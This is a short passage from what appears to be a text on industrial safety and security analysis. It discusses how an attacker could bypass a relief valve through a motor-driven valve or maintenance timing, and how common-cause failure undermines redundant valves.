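Some mechanical barriers are less separate from the computers than they look. If there is a motor-driven valve between the tank and the relief valve, an attacker may be able to close it remotely and cut off the relief valve, so the analyst should label the equipment around the barrier too. An attacker who can read the plant's maintenance schedule may also learn when the relief valve is out of service, in which case the limit of 0.01 no longer holds.

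Adding a second relief valve brings back the problem of common-cause failure. If the two valves failed independently, both would stick once in 10,000 demands, but with a beta factor of 0.05, both would stick about six times in 10,000. The causes that Burdick and colleagues list, such as grit, corrosion, heat and a maintenance worker repeating a mistake, can affect two mechanical valves as easily as two relays. There are decades of failure records for these causes, but not for attacks.
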